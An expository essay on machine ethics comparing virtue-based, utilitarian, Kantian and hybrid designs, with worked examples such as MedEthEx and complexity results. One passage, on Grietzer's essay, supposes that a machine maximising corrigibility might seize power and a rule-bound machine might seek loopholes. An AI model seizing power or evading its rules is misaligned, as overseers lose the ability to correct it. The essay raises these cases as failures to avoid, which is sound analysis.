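Stenseke admits several limits. Each kind of input goes to a single virtue, so an agent never has to choose between honesty and compassion. Real situations are much harder to match with virtues, and some moral goods may not fit on a numerical scale. The death rate is a crude utilitarian measure that leaves out values such as equality and freedom. Every run used only one kind of agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether generous agents could survive among selfish ones.

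### Consequentialism with habits?

Formally, Stenseke's agent looks for the policy (a rule linking situations to actions) that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ Φ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the expected sum of its rewards Φ over time, where γ can reduce the weight of later ones. If Φ measured everyone's well-being, this would be a utilitarian machine. Stenseke replies that outcomes guide the agent's learning, but its character produces its actions. An agent on the bridge doesn't calculate anything. It rescues because it has become courageous.

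That's accurate, but a consequentialist machine with trained habits would also fit the description. Cloos's Utilibot already used utility as its standard and a separate procedure to choose actions. Stenseke favours a hybrid of all three theories and doesn't claim that virtue ethics is superior to the others.

We can describe any consistent behaviour as maximising something, so the formula alone doesn't prove that the agent is a consequentialist. A better test is to change the incentives. We expect a courageous person to stay courageous when courage is no longer rewarded, whereas Stenseke's agent would gradually unlearn it. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) propose tests of this kind, in which researchers reverse a trained agent's incentives or change its partners and see whether its traits last. They leave open whether reinforcement learning can avoid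 reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward.

Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, accept that reward-driven agents might look consequentialist, and they want something besides the reward to motivate virtue. They would train agents in role-playing games such as *Papers, Please*, whose player is an immigration officer with a family to feed and bribes on offer. The moral problems emerge from many small decisions, which makes them more like everyday life than a runaway trolley. The designer specifies how often a virtuous agent would take each action, and the agent then maximises

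expected reward − λ × (average squared distance from the designer's pattern),

where a larger λ makes the pattern count for more. Suppose the pattern is to refuse bribes 95% of the time, and taking a bribe earns *b*. If the game has only this one decision, the agent does best by refusing with probability 0.95 − *b*/(2λ). With λ at 10, it refuses a bribe worth 1 unit 90% of the time and a bribe worth 10 units only 45% of the time. The extra term makes the agent more expensive to bribe, but it still has a price.

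Ghasemi and Crowley report that in a later experiment based on the game, agents chose the virtuous action more often as λ rose, and their behaviour approached the designer's pattern. With a large λ, though, the agent mostly reproduces that pattern, and the designer has supplied most of the practical wisdom.

### Other objections

Critics also say nobody can codify virtue ethics, because "do what a virtuous person would do" gives a machine nothing to compute. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse answers that each virtue and vice yields a rule, such as "do what is honest" or "don't be greedy". These rules, which she calls v-rules, help only a machine that can already recognise honesty and greed. Stenseke wrote in 2021 that no AI system could understand such terms in context, but current language models are much better at it than the systems of that time.

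The language of virtue can support opposite decisions. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of whether language models' moral judgments are consistent, includes the case of a remorseful employee. One statement defends leniency as mercy, and another defends dismissal as integrity. Each follows a v-rule, a rule to act as a particular virtue requires, and choosing between them would take practical wisdom.

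A virtuous machine may also struggle to justify its choice, whereas a Kantian machine can cite a principle and a utilitarian one the expected results. Berberich and Diepold concede that a virtuous machine would have to explain how its experience formed its character, which is especially difficult if that character is spread across the weights of a neural network.

Ryan Tonkens, who had argued that building a Kantian machine would violate Kant's principles, made a similar argument about virtuous machines in 2012. As Stenseke summarises it, it is unjust to force autonomous moral agents to do work they can't refuse, so virtuous engineers wouldn't create them. Stenseke would therefore build machines that lack human autonomy and can't suffer. This seems to avoid the injustice, but such machines have only the outward habits of a good person. Those habits may be enough for a care robot. Sanwoolu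 similarly thought that a machine could follow Kantian principles without being a Kantian agent.

Tonkens also asks whether engineers could make a machine more virtuous than they are. Vishwanath and colleagues aim only for a machine that behaves as well as people do in a particular setting, though they think it might sometimes make a choice its makers later recognise as better than their own.

Bauer (2020) raises a more serious challenge, arguing that a two-level utilitarian machine, which follows moral rules and calculates when no rule applies, would work as well as a virtuous one. BridgeWorld seems to support this, because a designer could work out the rule "attempt a rescue when the stream level is below 0" in one line and install it on the first day. Learning is more useful when the designer doesn't know the risks in advance, but a utilitarian machine can learn too, and it could learn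 to notice the woman on the bus. The two machines differ most when calculation conflicts with a good habit. The utilitarian machine has no reason to keep the habit if it is confident in its calculation, so a virtuous machine needs a reason to keep it.

### Virtue for language models

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that current language models have internal states that work somewhat like emotions but lack character in Aristotle's sense, which requires stable dispositions guided by practical wisdom. The strongest recent proposal for what such a character might involve is Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), on how virtuous AI systems should make decisions. It begins with practices such as mathematics, where good work tends to lead to more good work and mathematicians normally advance their subject by doing it well. Grietzer sums this up as "promote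 x x-ingly". A kind agent likewise wants more kindness in the world, but pursues it by kind means.

For kindness, the decision rule is roughly:

value of an act = *f*(how kind the act is) + *g*(how kind the agent's later acts will probably be).

Both parts have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. Suppose *f* runs from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 2. A cruel act that scores 1 now can't total more than 3, however much kindness it makes possible later, so the agent prefers a kind act that scores 8 now and makes no later kindness possible. But it would choose a slightly less kind act, scoring 7.5 now and 2 for the future, over one scoring 8 now and 1 for the future.

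Grietzer's rule supplies the reason the virtuous machine lacked, because under it a future benefit can outweigh only a small loss of kindness now. Once Bauer's machine starts calculating, a large enough future benefit could lead it to do almost anything.

Grietzer mainly applies the idea to corrigibility, a machine's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A machine that tried to maximise its corrigibility over its lifetime might seize power to stop anyone from making it less corrigible. A machine with a fixed rule against disobedience might look for ways around the rule. A machine that promoted corrigibility in a corrigible way would have no reason to seize power and would try to remain open to correction.

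Grietzer also expects such a character to be more stable, because success reinforces whatever produced it. A government that promotes democracy through a secret police strengthens the secret police. Success through kind acts strengthens kindness in the same way.

This depends on kind acts being an effective way to produce more kindness, which the essay supports with examples rather than experiments. The claim is plausible among people who return favours but less so among people who exploit them, a case BridgeWorld didn't test.

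The rule also needs a score for how kind each act is. Grietzer suggests that a language model could provide the first scores and human experts could judge the improved versions. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) tried something similar on a small scale. They ranked five responses to each of seven dilemmas by how well they expressed virtues such as justice and courage, and kept a ranking only if at least 95% of more than 100 evaluations confirmed it. But they chose dilemmas that avoided death, politics and religion. People would probably agree much less about whether to dismiss the remorseful employee.

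## Whether any single theory is enough

A utilitarian machine needs forecasts, a Kantian machine needs a correctly described maxim, and a virtuous machine needs long training. Anyone who wants to build in just one theory has to show that a computer can meet that theory's requirements and that people can accept the results.

### What a computer can work out

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) collects results from computer science on how hard these demands are to meet. Complexity theory studies how quickly the number of steps a program needs grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Growth like *n*² counts as tractable, but growth like 2ⁿ does not, because each added item doubles the number of steps and the problem soon becomes too large for any computer.

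Suppose a consequentialist machine can look up the value of any outcome in one step. If it can perform only one of *n* actions, it needs *n* lookups. If it can combine actions, it can't add their separate values, since two drugs that each help a patient may be dangerous together. It has to check every combination, and if the order matters, every ordering too.

| Available actions | Combinations | Ordered plans |
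|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

A real machine also has to forecast outcomes. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities that link them. Calculating exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If a machine sees only part of its surroundings and plans for an unlimited future, finding the best plan is undecidable, which means no program can do it in every case.

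Rules appear to need much less computation. Lindner and colleagues, cited by Stenseke, found that the time needed to check a plan against a simple duty-based standard grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. But a machine can apply "if X, do Y" quickly only if it can already recognise X and Y is always the right response. Stenseke makes a similar point about the Golden Rule. A machine could manage the 80 billion operations needed to check two actions against five preferences for each of eight billion people, but it could not feasibly find out what those preferences are.

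A further problem with the universal-law test is that it requires a search for a contradiction. In first-order logic, which has symbols for "all" and "some", no program can determine for every set of statements whether the set is consistent. A machine that has found no contradiction may therefore have no way to determine whether to approve the maxim or keep searching.

A virtuous machine does most of its work in advance. Learning theory gives a rough estimate of how many examples it needs:

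number of examples = (1/ε) × ln(*H*/δ),

where *H* is the number of hypotheses it is choosing between, ε is the error rate we'll tolerate and δ is the chance of ending up with a worse one. To pick out courageous acts with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence from a thousand candidate definitions, it needs about 198 labelled examples. A million candidates would need only about 336. This assumes that one of the candidates is right, that the labels are correct and that later situations resemble the examples. Even then, finding the right candidate can be NP-hard.

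Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The argument assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely accepted conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. It also concerns exact answers and worst cases. The difficulties in the table above don't affect a household robot choosing between four actions, and many larger problems have a structure that a program can exploit.

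Approximation is only a limited help. Even approximating probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general. It becomes easier if the network contains no probabilities close to zero, but a machine that ignored very unlikely events would ignore rare disasters. Other problems can't be approximated at all. One resembles running a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, where any unwatched child may be getting into trouble. Where approximation does work, someone must still decide how much moral value the machine may give up. If the best outcome is worth 100 and the program can guarantee only 50, we can't use complexity theory to decide whether 50 is acceptable.

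These results count against building a machine that has to find the best answer in every case, but they give little reason to prefer one theory over another. Stenseke warns that comparing the complexity of consequentialism and duty-based ethics can mislead, because some versions of each need far more computation than others. A utilitarian can use rules as shortcuts, as Cloos did in the Utilibot, and a Kantian who has to predict how everyone would respond to a universal law faces much the same forecasting problem as a utilitarian.

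### Duties that can be overridden

Anderson and Anderson abandoned utilitarianism for moral reasons, because it can justify sacrificing one person for others and ignores what people deserve, which depends on the past. Kant's theory protects rights better but, in their view, can neglect consequences. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* therefore adopts W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it.

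Suppose you've promised to clean your parents' gutters today, and a friend you owe a favour asks for a lift because her car has broken down. You have duties to keep your promise, to repay her and to help people, and you can't fully satisfy them all. Ross left such conflicts to intuition, which a machine doesn't have. The Andersons tried to have a program learn a principle for resolving them from cases on which ethicists agree.

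The program MedEthEx advises a doctor whose competent adult patient has refused a treatment. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores each option from −2 (a strong violation) to +2 (strong satisfaction) on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.

In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands that he may develop complications, which probably won't be severe.

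| | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The ethicists' answer is to accept, but adding the scores would favor trying again, since that totals 1 and accepting totals 0. The program therefore has to learn how the duties combine. It starts with a rule that is far too general and narrows it until it fits the training cases.

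This type of dilemma has 18 possible score profiles. After training on four, the program arrived at a principle that gave the right answer for the other 14. The principle is to challenge the patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose a great deal of benefit. Anderson and Anderson believe nobody had stated this principle before.

The result is neat but small. The answers for all 18 profiles came from one published discussion by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The test shows that their judgments follow a simple pattern, but not that the pattern is right. Much of the difficulty also comes before the learning starts, when someone has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous.

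The other theories treat the antibiotic case differently. On the scale that the utilitarian program Jeremy uses, trying again might have an even chance of annoying the patient (−1 × 0.5) and a small chance of persuading him and sparing him the complications (1 × 0.2). The total is −0.3, so the doctor should accept his decision. If he is easily persuaded, the chance of persuading him becomes 0.8 and the total rises to 0.3, so she should try again. If he would also have an even chance of feeling guilty about giving in, the total falls to −0.2 and she should accept his decision.

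A Kantian machine would first need the doctor's maxim. If she plans to frighten the patient by exaggerating the danger, her plan probably fails the universal-law test, since patients wouldn't believe such warnings if every doctor exaggerated. A plan to give him honest reasons probably passes. MedEthEx gives both plans the same scores. A virtuous doctor would also notice details missing from the scores, for example whether the patient seems frightened or has already had this conversation twice. She might ask one open question and then drop the subject.

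The approaches could all lead the doctor to respect the patient's refusal, but they disagree more sharply if the complications are likely to kill him. The learned principle still requires her to accept the refusal, because his decision is fully autonomous. The utilitarian sum would probably favor that she keep trying to persuade him.

### The objection to intuition

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim object that the Andersons train their program on intuitions, which are unreliable. Irrelevant details of a situation can change people's moral intuitions, and they argue that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable. They admit in a footnote that the review they cite for this compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions directly. Later work by Hooker, Kim and Thomas Donaldson cites studies that find biases in ethicists'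 judgments about cases.

The method also has nothing to learn from when ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson reply that we probably shouldn't let machines act in such cases, and that scoring the duties would at least show exactly where the ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good answer for a car in an emergency, but a weaker one for a medical adviser, which can hand the question back to the doctor.

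Hooker and Kim also think the scores fail to protect autonomy. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison by testifying falsely against her, which raises the share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to stop the plan, but if only one shareholder gains, −2 is enough. The score needed to protect her depends on the number of shareholders, which seems to have no bearing on the value of her freedom.

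It shouldn't, but the example assumes the machine adds up the scores, whereas the principle MedEthEx learned uses thresholds. Under that principle, a patient's fully autonomous decision stands however much good the doctor could do by challenging it. A similar principle could protect the manager, but the Andersons would still have to learn one for cases that affect third parties, which MedEthEx doesn't cover.

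Hooker and Kim's account of autonomy has a problem too. On their view, a machine violates someone's autonomy only by interfering with that person's plans. They conclude that a reminder system may tell a supervisor that a patient has skipped a medicine, even if the patient would rather it didn't, because a preference isn't a plan. They say the system needs informed consent if the patient would lose privileges as a result. But most people think that control over their medical information is part of autonomy, whether or not they have plans for it. Hooker and Kim could reply that this is just another intuition, but they would then need an independent reason to accept their definition, since it settles this case.

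### Putting the theories together

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, combine three tests. A plan must satisfy all of them:

- **Generalisation:** the agent can rationally believe that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted on it.
- **Autonomy:** the plan doesn't conflict with anyone else's ethical plans, unless they have given informed consent.
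- **Utility:** the plan produces at least as much utility as any other available plan that passes the first two tests.

Because utility is compared only among plans that have passed the other tests, it can't justify sacrificing the manager. Machine learning supplies the facts these tests need. For example, an ambulance driver might want to use the siren on every trip to arrive sooner. The generalisation test forbids this if other drivers would start ignoring sirens, and a learning system could estimate whether they would. Because the system learns only how people behave and the ethical principles come from elsewhere, Kim and colleagues hope to avoid inferring what people ought to do from what they actually do.

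Their treatment of risk is less convincing. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. If the driver doesn't brake, he will hit the pedestrian, so that plan fails the autonomy test. Braking might cause a crash with the car behind, but it passes because the driver can rationally believe that avoiding a crash is possible, even if it is unlikely. Braking is then the only plan left, so there is nothing to compare it with in the utility test. The verdict would be the same if a full bus were following instead and a fatal crash were 99% likely.

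McDonald (2022) argues in a published reply, *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, that the autonomy test is also too strict. If two guests at a party both plan to eat the last slice of brie, the one who gets there first spoils the other's plan without doing anything wrong. Under the utility test, a self-driving car asked to go and buy brie could respond by suggesting something more beneficial to society.

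McDonald's main objection is that applying Kant's ban on treating people merely as means takes ethical insight, both to recognise what makes someone a person and to tell using someone from *merely* using them. McDonald thinks the combined system lacks this insight. Language models have since become much better at interpreting people's reasons and plans, which weakens McDonald's doubts about what machines can do. But the objection still threatens the division of labour between facts and principles. A machine can't find out by observing drivers or shopkeepers whether someone in a permanent coma has plans that others must respect. If a learning system answers that question, it is making part of the ethical judgement itself.

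A machine can also be designed to account for uncertainty about which theory is true. Kyle Bogosian proposed this in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017), drawing on the philosopher William MacAskill. The machine divides its confidence among several theories, multiplies each theory's score for an act by its confidence in that theory, and adds the results. Suppose it has 60% confidence in the principle MedEthEx learned and 40% in utilitarianism. If the MedEthEx principle favours accepting the refusal by one point and utilitarianism favours trying again by one point, accepting wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the patient might die, utilitarianism could favour trying again by five points, and trying again would then win by 2 to 0.6.

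This gives an answer when the theories disagree and takes account of how much is at stake. But it requires a common scale, and neither theory defines how many points of utility equal one violation of autonomy. The designer has to choose that number, and in this example the choice determines the answer.

### Rigid, flexible and learned concepts

All of these systems also have to interpret words such as "harm" and "autonomy". Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that this leaves designers with three bad options.

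Designers can fix the meanings of a theory's terms rigidly, but a machine might then take Kant's ban on using people to forbid any physical damage to someone who isn't damaging anyone else. That rule would literally forbid surgery. They can leave the meanings flexible, but then the machine may find a loophole, as VIKI did in *I, Robot*. Or they can have the machine learn the meanings from human behaviour, but it will probably learn our moral failings too, and may be more capable of acting on them.

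Combining theories doesn't avoid this trilemma and may make it worse, since each added theory brings more concepts to interpret. Even the simple MedEthEx principle depends on the words "fully autonomous", and it is unclear whether a religious refusal is fully autonomous if the patient would lose his family by changing his mind.

Arvan thinks people handle such questions by imagining different pasts and futures and by negotiating meanings with one another. Hospital ethics committees seem to work roughly this way. Arvan also thinks machines could do this more reliably than we do. But the result of a negotiation depends on who takes part, so designers would still have to decide whose objections count.

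### Language models

Researchers can now train a language model on one theory at a time and see how it behaves. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small open model, Gemma 2, to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They rewarded the utilitarian version of the model for the two players' combined payoff and penalized the duty-based version for defecting against a player who had just cooperated.

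These rewards encourage the same behaviour towards cooperative opponents but not towards selfish ones. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Against someone who always defects, cooperating produces a total of 4 and defecting produces 2, so an agent maximising the utilitarian reward would let itself be exploited forever. The duty-based reward is the same for either action, because the opponent never cooperated.

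In the experiment, moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other games. This shows that a theory can shape a language model's behaviour once someone has turned the theory into a score. The game has only two actions, both already named, so the problem of describing a maxim doesn't arise.

AI companies face much messier situations, and Anthropic doesn't choose a single theory for its Claude models. In the constitution it published for them in January 2026, it generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, because judgment adapts better to unforeseen situations. It wants Claude to spread its confidence over different ethical views, much as Bogosian proposed. It also sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. For now, it wants Claude to put not undermining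 human oversight above its wider ethical judgment, in case training has given a model bad values without anyone noticing.

Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 puts human control first. A model that followed this ranking would stop when told to, even if it judged that stopping was wrong. Its makers would need less confidence in its moral judgment but more in the judgment of whoever gave the orders.
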